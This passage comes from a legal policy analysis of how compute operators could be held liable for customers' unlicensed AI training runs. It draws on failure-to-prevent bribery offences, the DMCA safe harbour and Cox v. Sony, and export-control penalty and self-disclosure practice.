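Two trials in 2027 may produce more guidance. For one of them, the Serious Fraud Office's *UK insurance broker charged with failure to prevent bribery* (2025) alleges that US-based intermediaries for United Insurance Brokers bribed officials in Ecuador to win reinsurance contracts worth $38 million. The trial is due in June 2027, according to MLex's *United Insurance Brokers faces June 2027 trial over Ecuadorian bribery claims*, and would be the first SFO case on this offence to be heard by a jury. Insurance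 Business' *UIBL faces SFO corporate bribery case over Ecuador contracts* reports that the company has stressed that the allegations concern outside intermediaries and not its own staff. The trial could therefore clarify how closely a firm must supervise people it does not employ.

The tax authority, HMRC, took almost eight years to bring its first case under the 2017 offences. Simmons & Simmons' *First prosecution for failure to prevent facilitation of tax evasion* (2025) reports that the defendant is Bennett Verby, an accountancy firm in Stockport, and that the trial will start in September 2027. *HMRC initiates first corporate prosecution under "failure to prevent" tax evasion laws* (Craggs and Sloane, 2025) notes that critics had increasingly attacked HMRC for not using its powers.

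### Did the offences change how companies behave?

There is little evidence on whether the Bribery Act 2010 has reduced bribery, mainly because successful bribery leaves no public record. The British government surveyed 500 small and medium-sized exporters for a study published in 2015. About two-thirds had heard of the Act or of the new corporate liability, and about four in ten said they had procedures to prevent bribery. But the survey had no comparable figures from before the Act took effect in 2011 and no comparison group of foreign firms, and it relied on what companies reported about themselves. It therefore cannot show how many of the procedures existed because of the Act, or whether they stopped any bribes.

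Stefan Zeume's *Bribes and Firm Value* (2017) has a stronger design. It treats the passage of the Bribery Act as a shock that affected companies differently depending on where they did business. British companies with operations in highly corrupt regions lost market value when the Act passed, and afterwards they expanded there more slowly than similar companies from continental Europe.

This suggests that investors and managers took the Act seriously. It does not isolate the effect of section 7, because the Act introduced several offences at once. A fall in share price may also reflect the cost of compliance as much as the loss of bribes. Slower expansion into corrupt countries is ambiguous too. Some companies may have given up contracts they could win only by bribery, while others may have given up honest business because they could not be sure what their agents would do. Compute operators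 that responded in the second way would turn away legitimate customers (over-refusal).

The government has not established whether the "failure to prevent" offences reduce crime by companies' employees. The Home Office's *Introducing a failure to prevent fraud offence* (2025), an assessment of the newest offence, drew on the earlier ones to estimate companies' costs, not the effect on crime.

### The six principles as duties for a compute operator

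The principles transfer to licence checks fairly easily if the operator applies them to its customers. The middle column of the table states each principle as a duty, and the right-hand column shows what difference it might have made to Harrow.

| Principle | Duty for the operator | Effect in Harrow's case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proportionate procedures | Scale the checks to the computing power on order, with the strictest for any customer that could cross the licensing threshold | Few questions for a customer with eight chips, and many for one with 60,000 |
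| Top-level commitment | Make a director responsible for the rules, and let no sales manager waive them | Someone with no commission at stake decides what to do about the blank licence number |
| Risk assessment | Write down how customers might hide an unlicensed run, and update the list regularly | Split accounts are on the list before Pell opens three |
| Due diligence | Identify the customer's real owners, confirm the licence with the regulator and search for linked accounts | Harrow finds out who controls the holding company, or declines the order |
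| Communication and training | Teach sales, billing and engineering staff the red flags, and give them one place to report them | The email, the shared address and the traffic between clusters reach the same desk |
| Monitoring and review | Keep adding up usage during the contract, and test whether staff follow the rules | Harrow has a chance to stop the run before day 100 |

Due diligence changes the most when the bribery guidance is applied to compute operators. In the guidance, it covers the people a company hires to act for it, who will usually answer questions because they want the work. A compute operator would be questioning its customers, who can take their orders elsewhere. Pell might have done so as soon as Harrow asked about its owners, unless every operator had to ask the same question.

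The Ministry of Justice also expects a court to focus on the procedures aimed at the person who committed the offence. Harrow could therefore have excellent defences against hackers that would not help it in a case about Pell. A company's resources matter too. The ministry suggests that a very small business can rely largely on spoken briefings, though Skansen's experience is a reason to keep a note of them.

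### A customer does not act for the operator

Section 7 is difficult to apply to compute mainly because Pell is not Harrow's associate. The Act defines an associated person as someone who performs services for the company, but Harrow performs services for Pell. The bribe must also be intended to bring the company business. Pell trained its model for its own benefit, and the rent it paid Harrow was only a cost. The ministry thinks it very unlikely that an indirect benefit would be enough to prove the necessary intention, so a law that copied section 7 word for word would not reach Harrow.

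The tax offences are a closer fit. They involve a taxpayer, who can be an ordinary customer, evading tax, a person associated with a company deliberately helping, and the company failing to prevent that help. In an AI version, Pell would train without a licence, a Harrow employee would knowingly help it, and Harrow would be liable unless it had reasonable procedures. If an account manager had suggested the three accounts in return for a bribe from Pell, the offence would cover Harrow even if nobody else there knew. It would not cover the original facts, because Harrow's employees were careless and none of them set out to help.

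A reseller that finds customers for Harrow on commission performs a service for Harrow and is probably an associate, but one that buys capacity from Harrow and rents it out on its own account looks more like a customer. Under section 8, courts must consider all the circumstances and not merely the nature of the relationship. This makes it harder for a company to avoid liability by redrafting a contract, but it also makes the result harder to predict.

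Lawmakers could drop the requirement that the offender be an associate and make operators liable for customers' unlicensed runs, subject to a defence of reasonable procedures. The objection is that companies are liable for their agents because they choose them, instruct them and profit from what they do, whereas Harrow gave Pell no instructions. Shops do not normally commit a crime when a customer misuses what they sell, and the ministry draws a similar line between a supplier that performs services for a company and one that only sells it goods.

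On the other hand, Harrow has more control over Pell's run than Ultra's head office had over a meeting in Algiers. Harrow owns the machines, can see how many are in use, and can switch them off. The ministry treats the level of control as relevant to whether procedures are adequate, and the same reasoning could justify the wider offence for operators that control the servers. The offence would be much harder to justify for a landlord without access to the servers.

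Even then, prosecutors would have to prove that an unlicensed run took place, and Pell's was only about 11% over the threshold. If its chips had run at 30% of their peak speed instead of 34%, they would have performed about 9.8 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold. If Pell had deleted its records, Harrow might raise a reasonable doubt without needing its defence. A separate, simpler offence of failing to check a licence or keep usage logs would avoid this problem.

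### Standards or checklists

The remaining dispute is whether the law should tell operators exactly what to do. A standard such as "reasonable procedures" can adapt to new methods of evasion and to the operator's size, and it makes it harder to comply only on paper. Ultra's forms and authorisations might have satisfied an inspector who checked only that they existed. The Ministry of Justice similarly says that certificates from independent anti-bribery schemes do not necessarily prove that a company's procedures are adequate.

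A checklist gives operators certainty, which should make them less likely to turn away lawful customers, and a regulator could verify compliance without a trial. It would also suit a treaty better, since judges and juries in different countries would interpret "reasonable" differently. US copyright law, with its statutory safe harbour for internet providers, is closer to this approach.

British experience adds a practical argument for the checklist. Courts usually clarify vague standards by applying them, but section 7 has produced hardly any contested verdicts in 15 years. Companies settle because a trial could cost them far more. Unlicensed training runs will probably be much rarer than bribes, and few operators could host one, so courts might take decades to explain which licence checks are reasonable.

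Combining a checklist with a general procedures defence seems better than using either alone. The regulator could publish a short list of compulsory steps, such as confirming the licence number and adding up the compute used by linked accounts. An operator that took every step would be presumed to have reasonable procedures, and the authority would have to prove otherwise, for instance by showing that staff had ignored a red flag. An operator that skipped a step would have to prove that its procedures were reasonable, just as companies bear the burden of proof under section 7 of the Bribery Act 2010.

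This would give Harrow most of the certainty of a list without excusing an account manager who completed the list while suspecting that Pell had no licence. It would work only if the authority could inspect Harrow's records, since without them the authority would have little chance of rebutting the presumption. The regulator would also have to decide whether an operator partway through a 100-day contract must repeat its checks when the list changes.

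## The copyright safe harbour for internet providers and Cox v. Sony

An internet company whose customers share pirated music is in much the same position as Harrow. The customers break the law on its equipment, it earns money from them, and it can cut them off. Since 1998 US copyright law has offered such companies a safe harbour under section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). In March 2026 the Supreme Court removed most of internet access companies' reason to use it.

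Section 512 was a compromise between copyright owners and technology companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that the owners feared mass copying online, while the companies feared that uncertainty about their liability would stifle innovation. A company that meets the section's conditions pays no damages for its customers' infringement, although a court can still order it to cut off a particular customer.

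### Four activities and their conditions

The statute, which appears in govinfo's *Title 17—Copyrights*, sets separate conditions for four activities.

| Activity | Example | Duty after a copyright owner's notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carrying data | A home broadband company | None to remove anything |
| Keeping temporary copies to speed up access | A network that stores popular web pages | Remove the copy if the original site has removed the material, or a court has ordered it to |
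| Hosting what users upload | YouTube | Remove the material promptly |
| Linking to material | A search engine | Remove the link promptly |

Broadband companies don't have to remove material because the download is already over by the time a notice arrives. But all four kinds of provider must have, and "reasonably implement", a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts "in appropriate circumstances". Hosts and search engines also lose protection if they know about infringing material and leave it up.

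Providers do not have to monitor their services or look for infringement. Copyright owners do the searching, and their notices must identify the work and the infringing material. If a notice to a host leaves out these details, it does not count as evidence of what the host knew.

The statute applies to each activity separately, so a company that both carries data and hosts videos has different duties for each. A licensing law could likewise give a hyperscaler different duties for renting out chips in one building and leasing empty space in another.

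### Red flags in Viacom v. YouTube

A host can lose the safe harbour without receiving a notice if it is aware of "facts or circumstances from which infringing activity is apparent". Lawyers call this red-flag knowledge. The leading case on its meaning is *Viacom v. YouTube* (2012), a federal appeals court decision available on FindLaw. The media company Viacom and other copyright owners sued over about 79,000 clips. YouTube employees had estimated that 75–80% of its streams contained copyrighted material, and the owners argued that this general awareness should be enough to disqualify YouTube from the safe harbour.

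The court disagreed. A host keeps its protection if it promptly removes infringing material it learns about, and it can remove only material it can identify. So the removal requirement applies only when the host knows about a specific infringement, or knows facts that would make one obvious to a reasonable person.

This duty is much weaker than the one under export control, where a red flag obliges a company to make enquiries. In copyright, a trial court in California held in 2009 that facts are not red flags if the provider would have to investigate them to identify the infringement. Pell's three accounts with one billing address would clearly call for questions under the BIS approach, but they probably would not count as a red flag in copyright, because somebody at Harrow would have had to work out what they meant.

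YouTube still did not win outright, because some of its founders' emails discussed particular clips. One founder wanted to keep a CNN clip of the space shuttle, reasoning that CNN would need about two weeks to send a legal letter. The appeals court sent the case back for the trial judge to decide whether the emails concerned any of the clips in the lawsuit. It also held that wilful blindness to specific infringements could count as knowledge, but that this did not create a general duty to monitor. The parties settled in 2014, according to Mass Law Blog's *Second Circuit Revisits DMCA “Red Flag” Safe Harbor, Building on YouTube Legacy* (2025).

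The court also had to resolve a contradiction in the statute. A host loses protection if it profits directly from infringement that it has the "right and ability to control", yet the safe harbour requires hosts to be able to remove material. The court concluded that control must mean more than the power to remove. In 2025 the same court let the video site Vimeo keep its protection even though its employees had commented on and curated hundreds of videos containing copyrighted music, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Second Circuit Clarifies When Content Moderation Risks DMCA Safe Harbor*. A safe harbour for compute operators would need to define control with similar care, since every cloud company can switch off its customers' machines.

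### How Cox lost its safe harbour

Cox Communications sells internet access to about six million American subscribers. In 2013 and 2014, MarkMonitor, a company working for Sony and other record labels, sent Cox 163,148 notices. Each identified an internet address from which somebody had shared music illegally.

Cox warned a subscriber after the second infringement notice. After further notices it suspended the connection, at first until the subscriber responded and later until the subscriber phoned and heard a warning. After 13 notices it could close the account. It closed only 32 accounts for infringement during the period, while it disconnected hundreds of thousands of subscribers for not paying their bills. Cox maintained that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement it identified. Sony replied with emails in which employees complained about the notices and preferred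 to keep the subscribers' money.

Cox could not rely on the safe harbour because of an earlier lawsuit over similar conduct, brought by another music company, BMG. The evidence in that case showed that for years Cox had reconnected almost every subscriber it cut off for infringement and reset their count of notices. It later stopped reconnecting them, but then closed hardly any accounts. In 2018 the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and nearby states, held that Cox had not reasonably implemented its policy. It also rejected Cox's argument that only a court could decide who was a repeat infringer.

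Section 512 is therefore less predictable than a fixed list of steps. It does not specify how many notices make someone a repeat infringer or how quickly an account must be closed, and providers waited two decades for the Fourth Circuit to decide who counts as a repeat infringer. When Cox got this wrong, it lost its protection against every claim from the period, including claims about subscribers it had handled properly. A licensing law could avoid much of this by stating in numbers what an operator has to do and reducing its protection in proportion to the requirements it missed.

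### From a $1 billion verdict to none

Sony and other labels sued Cox in 2018 under two kinds of liability that judges had developed, since the Copyright Act does not expressly make anyone liable for another person's infringement. Contributory liability, as lower courts then understood it, applied to a company that knew about an infringement and materially contributed to it. Vicarious liability applied to a company that could supervise the infringer and profited directly from the infringement, even if it didn't know about it.

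In 2019 a jury found Cox liable on both grounds and awarded $1 billion, which Stohr, in *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits*, puts at almost $100,000 per instance of infringement. The law allows between $750 and $150,000 for each work if the infringement is wilful, so the jury could have awarded anywhere from about $7.5 million to $1.5 billion for the 10,017 works in the case. At a hypothetical $60 a month, one subscriber's bills would take almost 139 years to cover the award for a single work. Awards this large give providers an obvious reason to disconnect people too readily.

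The Fourth Circuit reversed the finding of vicarious liability in 2024 because subscribers paid a flat monthly fee whatever they did online, so Cox did not profit directly from infringement. But the court upheld contributory liability, because Cox had kept serving subscribers it knew to be repeat infringers. It ordered a new trial on damages, which never took place.

On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Cox. In an opinion by Justice Thomas, it held that a service provider is contributorily liable only if it *intended* customers to use its service for infringement. A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement, for example by advertising the service as a way to infringe, or that it tailored the service to infringement, so that the service has no substantial lawful use. Cox had done neither, and knowing that some subscribers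 would infringe and failing to stop them did not make it liable.

Sony objected that this made the safe harbour pointless, since providers would have no liability to be protected from. Thomas answered that the DMCA created defences, not duties, and that under section 512, failing to qualify for the safe harbour must not count against a provider's other defences. Cox's own lawyer had conceded at the hearing that the safe harbour would do nothing in future under such a rule.

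Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority's rule was far too narrow. She would have kept liability for knowingly aiding a wrongdoer, and warned that providers could now sell connections to every infringer "without lifting a finger to prevent infringement". In *Getting Online Copyright Right*, Cotropia and Gibson (2026) say the majority "mangles the ordinary meaning of 'intent'", though they caution critics against focusing on details and overlooking the larger picture.

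The decision quickly affected other lawsuits. In April the Supreme Court set aside a similar ruling against the internet provider Grande. Van der Sar's *RCN Urges Judge to Toss the Major Labels' 'Last' Piracy Liability Lawsuit* reports that record labels dropped their cases against other providers, and that RCN asked a court to dismiss what it called the last such case. Hosts still have a reason to follow section 512. Ochoa's *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* points out that they may face direct or vicarious liability, neither of which depends on intent.

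### Twitter v. Taamneh and general services

Sotomayor relied partly on *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a case about a 2017 attack in which a gunman from the Islamic State group killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub. A victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a US anti-terrorism statute for aiding and abetting the attack. The family argued that the companies knew the group used their platforms to recruit and raise money, and had done too little to remove it.

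The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. Aiding and abetting requires conscious, culpable participation in the wrong, and the companies had offered the group the same services as everyone else. The family had not linked those services closely enough to the nightclub attack. The Court also found no duty for a communications company to drop customers after discovering that they used its service illegally.

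The Court suggested that a supplier might still be liable if it provided a routine service in an unusual way, or sold something so dangerous that supplying a terrorist group would amount to helping it. A prosecutor could argue that 60,000 AI chips are closer to dangerous goods than a Twitter account is. Harrow could reply that most large clusters do lawful work and that it rented to Pell on its usual terms.

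### An operator with no statutory duty

Suppose Congress made it unlawful to train above the threshold without a licence, but did not mention operators. *Cox* interprets copyright law and would not automatically govern the new statute. But Thomas based it partly on a wider principle, that when Congress makes one party liable for another's wrong, it ordinarily does so expressly. A court that followed this principle would probably not hold Harrow liable in a civil case, even if Pell's engineer had told Harrow that the regulator had refused the application. Harrow might be liable if it had suggested the three accounts to Pell, since that would be inducement.

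If unlicensed training were a federal crime, the general law on accomplices would apply without a special clause. Prosecutors would still have to prove that Harrow intended to help Pell commit the crime, and the carelessness in the original facts does not prove that intent.

Sotomayor's approach would treat a knowing operator more harshly. She excused Cox because a notice identified only a connection, which anyone in the household, or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password, might have used. Harrow knows which company rents its chips. Once the engineer had spoken, it would also know who was breaking the law and on which machines, and could be almost certain that the run would continue. Under the common-law rule she cited, a person who goes ahead knowing that a result is substantially certain counts as having intended it.

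Ochoa criticises the majority for treating a service like a product. In 1984 the Supreme Court refused to hold Sony liable for what buyers recorded on its video recorders, because Sony lost control of the recorders when it sold them. An internet provider, by contrast, deals with its customers every month and can stop serving them. The criticism is even stronger for compute, because the training runs on Harrow's own machines.

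The rule on vicarious liability, which *Cox* did not change, would also fit Harrow better than it fitted Cox. Pell paid Harrow $288 million for the chips that performed the run, whereas Cox's subscribers paid the same flat fee whatever they did. But judges developed that rule for copyright, and lawmakers could not count on courts to extend it to AI training.

Trademark law offers more useful wording. Under a 1982 Supreme Court decision, a supplier is liable if it keeps supplying someone it "knows or has reason to know" is infringing a trademark. Law360's *Cox, Hikma Rulings Set Stage For Trademark Liability Fights* describes this rule as older and potentially broader than those for copyright and patents. Defendants may now challenge it because judges created it, but Congress could write the same words into a licensing statute. "Reason to know" would probably cover Harrow's carelessness.

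A safe harbour means little without liability, so a licensing law has to create the duty before the safe harbour. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could repair the DMCA by making some of its conditions mandatory. The European Union's Digital Services Act already protects hosts from liability for material they do not know is illegal, while separately obliging them to process notices and explain removals. Regulators can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for neglecting those obligations, even if no court holds it responsible for a user's post.

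### Evidence of wrongful removal

Section 512 makes it safer for a host to remove material than to keep it. A host that removes lawful material in good faith is generally not liable to the user if it notifies the user and follows the procedure for objections. A user who objects can get the material back after 10 to 14 business days, unless the copyright owner sues first. People who send mistaken notices are liable only if they knowingly misrepresent the facts.

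The best-known study of the results is *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), by Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield. They examined by hand a random sample of 1,826 removal requests from a public archive of more than 108 million, nearly all sent to Google's search engine over six months. In 4.2% of the sample, the targeted material plainly did not match the work the sender claimed to own. At that rate, the whole set would contain about 4.5 million such mistakes. About 28% raised other questions about validity, such as whether the request met the statutory requirements or whether the use might be lawful.

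These figures cover requests rather than removals, and a questionable request may still concern pirated material. The figures also come mainly from automated notices to one company. But in interviews for the same project, some smaller providers said they removed material even when they doubted the request, because they might lose the safe harbour if they refused. Few users objected, so the objection procedure corrected few mistakes.

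European data are more plentiful but less informative. *Automated Transparency* (Rishabh Kaushal and colleagues, 2024) analysed 131 million explanations that platforms filed under the Digital Services Act in one month. Platforms almost always cited their own terms of service instead of a law. The filings do not include the removed material, so nobody can calculate from them how much of it was lawful. For a 2024 study by The Future of Free Speech, a think tank, lawyers assessed comments that had disappeared from large Facebook pages and YouTube channels in France, Germany and Sweden. They judged at least 87.5% of the comments in every sample lawful. This does not show that the Act caused the deletions, since platforms and page owners also remove spam and insults that no law forbids.

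### What carries over to training runs

Section 512 exempts providers from monitoring because the volume of material is unmanageable. By 2010 YouTube's users were uploading more than 24 hours of video every minute, and watching it all would have taken over 4,000 people working eight-hour shifts. Harrow might have a dozen customers that rent enough chips to cross the licensing threshold, and it could check all their licences in an afternoon. The argument against general monitoring still holds for customers' code and data, where Lu's privacy objections apply.

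A system of warnings also makes sense only if the early offences are tolerable. Allowing thirteen notices may be reasonable when each concerns a few songs, but a developer needs only one unlicensed run to produce a dangerous model. Cox's 98% figure, even if it is right, measures the share of infringements that stopped after they had begun. A compute operator can instead refuse to switch on the machines until it has confirmed the licence.

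Notices would be a poor substitute for that check because few outsiders could send them. Record labels lose money from piracy and can pay MarkMonitor to find it on open file-sharing networks. Pell's run took place inside Harrow's building, where no such software could detect it. For the same reason, the *Viacom* rule on specific knowledge is unsuitable for compute. It works tolerably for YouTube because notices supply that knowledge, but Harrow might never receive a notice and could remain innocent by not looking.

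Notices could still help if a regulator or a whistleblower discovered a run that had passed the first check. The regulator's notice could require the operator to stop the run within hours. A notice from anyone else should lead only to an enquiry and a report, because a competitor could otherwise halt a rival's training with a false accusation.

Stopping a lawful run by mistake would also cost far more than removing a lawful video. A YouTube user might wait ten business days to get a clip restored. If a licensed developer had to wait that long to get 60,000 chips back, two weeks' rent at $2 per chip-hour would come to about $40 million. A licensing regime would need an appeal that takes hours, which is feasible if the regulator can confirm a licence number from its own register. The operator could be immune while it waits for the regulator's answer, and liable for the customer's losses if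 it kept the machines off after the licence was confirmed.

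## Export-control settlements and credit for self-disclosure

Since outsiders could rarely detect an unlicensed run, a regulator would depend heavily on operators to report their own mistakes. Under US export controls, a company that has broken the rules can look up roughly what it will pay if it reports the violation itself, and what it risks if BIS finds out some other way.

### How BIS calculates a penalty

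According to BIS's *Penalties*, the maximum civil penalty since January 2025 has been $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The maximum therefore rises with the value of the transaction once that value exceeds about $187,000.

Below that ceiling, BIS starts from a base penalty that depends on whether the company disclosed the violation and whether the case is "egregious". The guidelines in BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 766* reserve that word for particularly serious violations, judged mainly by how wilful or reckless the company was, what its managers knew, and how much harm the violation did to national security or foreign policy. BIS generally values a lease of American goods at the value of the lease. If it treated Pell's $288 million rental in the same way, the grid for Harrow would be:

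| | Not egregious | Egregious |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harrow disclosed | Up to half the transaction value: $144 million | Up to half the statutory maximum: $288 million |
| Harrow did not disclose | Up to the transaction value: $288 million | Up to the statutory maximum: $576 million |

BIS then adjusts the base penalty. Concealment, a pattern of violations and the involvement of senior managers count against a company. Stopping the conduct at once, fixing the controls that failed, giving investigators exceptional help and reporting somebody else's violation count in its favour. A compliance programme helps if it uncovered the problem, but finding a significant violation and deliberately not disclosing it counts against the company. BIS also considers whether it would probably have granted a licence. An AI regulator could likewise distinguish a developer that let a valid licence lapse from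 one whose application it had refused.

BIS closes many cases of careless violations with no action or a warning letter, so they never reach the penalty grid. Harrow is unlikely to be treated this way, even though nobody there noticed anything. BIS makes an exception when there are aggravating factors, and a frontier model trained without a licence would surely count as serious harm to the purpose of the rules.

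BIS can suspend a fine that a company cannot afford. Mondaq's *BIS Settles with Semiconductor Equipment Manufacturer That Exported EAR99 Technology* describes a $1.7 million penalty on Coastal, a small firm. BIS suspended the penalty for a year on condition that Coastal's staff took training and the firm audited itself. A similar arrangement might suit a small reseller of computing power that made an honest mistake, but it would do little to deter one that already planned to close.

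BIS can also deny a company its export privileges, which bars it from taking part in any transaction in goods subject to US export rules. An operator under a denial order could not buy American chips or get its existing ones serviced. BIS often suspends the order for a few years, during which it can still activate it. It has occasionally done so, most famously against ZTE.

The present guidelines, issued in September 2024, put into regulation three earlier policy memoranda on the benefits of disclosing and the risks of not doing so, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Amends Voluntary Self-Disclosure Process and Penalty Guidelines* (2024) explains. They also removed a cap on the base penalty for non-egregious violations that a company disclosed. Under the 2016 version, that penalty was half the transaction value, up to $125,000 per violation, according to Steptoe's *New BIS Enforcement Guidance Yields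 Useful Insight but Few Practical Changes*. With that cap, Harrow's base penalty would have been at most $375,000 if BIS had counted Pell's three accounts as three violations, compared with up to $144 million now.

The new text is less predictable as well as harsher. The old text set the base penalty at half the value, whereas the current grid sets it at "up to" half, so a company considering disclosure knows the maximum base penalty but not what BIS will charge.

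In February the head of export enforcement told Congress that the penalties were still "not enough to punish and deter bad actors" (Commerce Department, 2026). A bill described in *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement* (Office of Congressman Keith Self, 2025) would raise the maximum to $1.2 million or four times the transaction value. With that maximum, a chance of punishment of about 4% would be enough to deter Harrow from seeking its $50 million profit, down from about 9%. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) notes that government training and outreach have slowed, which is a problem for companies that break complicated rules by accident.

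### The sanctions office and the prosecutors

BIS borrowed its grid from the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which enforces economic sanctions and adopted a similar grid in 2009, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Publishes Proposed Revisions to BIS Export Penalty Guidelines*. OFAC has kept the caps that BIS dropped. When a violation is self-disclosed, OFAC's base penalty is half the transaction value, capped at about $189,000 per violation, if the case is non-egregious, and half the statutory maximum, without that cap, if it is egregious.

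For Harrow's three accounts, OFAC's method gives a penalty of at most about $567,000 if the case is not egregious and $288 million if it is. That roughly 500-fold difference is too large for a firm near the borderline. Under the BIS grid, a finding that the case is egregious can only double the base penalty. A licensing regime with penalties tied to large rental contracts would do better to copy BIS here, because otherwise operators would put their effort into arguing about whether their cases are egregious.

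Prosecutors have a separate policy for wilful violations. In March 2026 the Justice Department replaced its various divisions' rules with one policy for all corporate crime except antitrust. According to Morrison Foerster's *DOJ National Security Division Issues First “Near-Miss” Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2026), the department will generally decline to prosecute a company that discloses voluntarily, co-operates fully and fixes the problem promptly, provided there are no aggravating circumstances. A company that acts in good faith but narrowly fails to meet these conditions will generally get a non-prosecution agreement, with a fine 50–75% below the bottom of the normal range.

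This is more generous than the old national-security policy because the expected result of disclosure is now no prosecution at all. Under the old policy, it was a non-prosecution agreement, as Steptoe's *DOJ Confirms New Corporate Enforcement Policy Applies to Export Control* points out.

Extreme Networks, which makes networking equipment for AI and cloud data centres, was the first company placed in the "near-miss" category. Employees of its Russian subsidiary had hidden from its compliance staff that some equipment was going to a missile manufacturer. A whistleblower alerted the company in April 2022. It investigated, received more allegations and investigated again. In October a journalist called, and Extreme disclosed the matter to prosecutors a few days before the article appeared. The department decided that this was too late to count as voluntary.

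Extreme paid about $976,000 to the Justice Department and, as Mr. Sanctions' *Extreme Networks Settles with OFAC for $1,529,685 for Apparent Violations* (2026) reports, a further $1.53 million to OFAC for nine apparent violations. Together that is about five times the revenue from the sales, which was under $500,000. The OFAC figure matches its grid to the dollar if the maximum was $377,700 per violation:

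9 × $377,700 × ½ × 0.9 = $1,529,685

This suggests that OFAC treated the case as egregious but self-disclosed, then reduced the penalty by another 10%. If so, OFAC counted the disclosure as voluntary and prosecutors did not. OFAC mainly considers whether the government already knew, while prosecutors also refuse full credit when exposure is imminent. A licensing treaty should choose one test, because an operator that must decide within hours whether to report has no time to reconcile two.

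### Four companies and what they paid

The settlements below all involved sales to Chinese companies or institutions on the US Entity List, whose members cannot receive controlled goods without a licence.

| Company | Credit for self-disclosure | Value of the exports | BIS penalty | Penalty as a share of value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seagate (2023) | No | $1.1 billion | $300 million | 27% |
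| Cadence (2025) | No | About $45 million to the main customer | $95 million | About 200% |
| Applied Materials (2026) | No | $126 million | $252.5 million | 200% |
| Bosch (2026) | Yes | $72 million | $36 million | 50% |

Seagate sold more than seven million hard drives to Huawei after an August 2020 rule required a licence. Its two main competitors stopped selling to Huawei, and Seagate took over that business. It did not disclose the sales. The $300 million penalty is still BIS's largest, but the statutory maximum was about $2.2 billion, and BIS let Seagate pay $15 million a quarter. BIS estimated that the penalty was more than twice Seagate's profit on the sales. By Becker's condition, a penalty of twice the profit deters only if the chance of punishment is above 50%.

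Cadence makes software and hardware for designing chips. Its Chinese subsidiary supplied a military university under another name, and some employees knew who the real customer was. The company pleaded guilty, and Hughes Hubbard's *$140M US Export Controls Enforcement Action* (2025) puts the total cost at more than $140 million, including the BIS penalty. According to Fenwick's *DOJ and BIS Flex Enforcement Priorities*, Cadence received only a small discount on its penalty because it had not disclosed the sales and its cooperation was limited. It shared its findings and arranged interviews, but did not proactively obtain messages from its staff in China or make those staff available. A cloud company with a subsidiary abroad could face the same difficulty, especially if local law restricts what information can leave the country.

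Applied Materials, a maker of chip-manufacturing machines, paid more in export-control settlements in 2026 than any other company. In September 2020 BIS told it by letter that it needed a licence to supply the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. The company had already planned to move part of its assembly to South Korea, and the day after the letter arrived a manager told staff to go into "hyper drive" on the plan. The company then partly built machines in Massachusetts, finished them in South Korea and shipped them to China.

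Applied Materials' trade experts believed that its machines became foreign if enough work was done on them in Korea. They took this test, "substantial transformation", from customs law, but it does not appear in the export regulations. The compliance software blocked shipments to SMIC, but staff overrode the block whenever a machine passed their mistaken checklist. BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026) accepts that this was a misunderstanding, yet the penalty was exactly twice the equipment's value of $126,250,150. BIS (2026) confirms that this penalty was the maximum.

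An honest mistake of law therefore brought no visible reduction in the penalty. That seems harsh, though Applied Materials had applied for more than 1,100 licences and could have asked BIS whether the plan was lawful. An operator that relies on its own theory that a customer's training falls below the threshold should expect little leniency if it could have asked the regulator.

The order also shows the limits of capping penalties based on the value of the transaction. Applied Materials stood to lose more than $1 billion a year if SMIC took all its business elsewhere, about four times the largest penalty BIS could impose. A cloud company might similarly overlook one customer's missing licence to keep that customer's ordinary business for the next ten years. BIS responded with a three-year denial order, suspended as long as Applied Materials pays on time and completes two audits. A new violation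 is not listed as grounds for ending the suspension, but it should be in an order against a compute operator.

Two subsidiaries of Bosch, the German engineering company, sold sensors and car software to Huawei for four years. Bosch disclosed the sales and co-operated, and BIS set a penalty equal to half the value of the exports (Holland & Knight, 2026). That rate was a quarter of Applied Materials' rate. Disclosure explains only part of the difference, because halving the statutory maximum of 200% of the transaction value gives 100%. To reach 50%, BIS must also have treated the case as less serious or found other reasons for leniency, and consumer sensors are less sensitive than machines for making chips.

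Disclosure also does not explain all the differences in penalty rates in the table. Seagate did not self-disclose, yet it paid a lower rate than Bosch. BIS has since changed its guidelines and its leadership, so the two cases are not a fair test, but a company reading past settlements in 2023 could easily have concluded that not disclosing would cost it little.

### When prosecutors decline

Bosch also avoided prosecution. According to Debevoise's *Bosch Declination Offers First Look at National Security Division’s Application* (2026), it was the first company to do so under the March policy, after reporting to the department's export-control section. Morrison Foerster adds that the disclosure counted as timely even though Bosch had not finished its own investigation.

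Bosch agreed to give up $11,430,098 in profits, according to the Justice Department's *National Security Division Announces First Declination Under the Department-wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*. Most of that sum was suspended. BIS (2026) reports that Bosch paid about $3.6 million and that BIS reduced its own penalty by the same amount, so the total remained about $36 million.

In an earlier case, a salesperson at MilliporeSigma, a supplier of biochemicals, helped an outsider buy products at a discount by pretending they were for a university laboratory in Florida. The products went to China with false export papers. The company told prosecutors about a week after it hired outside lawyers, long before it understood the whole scheme. In May 2024 it became the first company that the National Security Division declined to prosecute under its previous policy, according to Mondaq's *Voluntary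 Self-Disclosure Leads to National Security Division's First Declination to Prosecute Company*. The decision was fairly easy because the salesperson was a rogue employee and the company was in part a victim.

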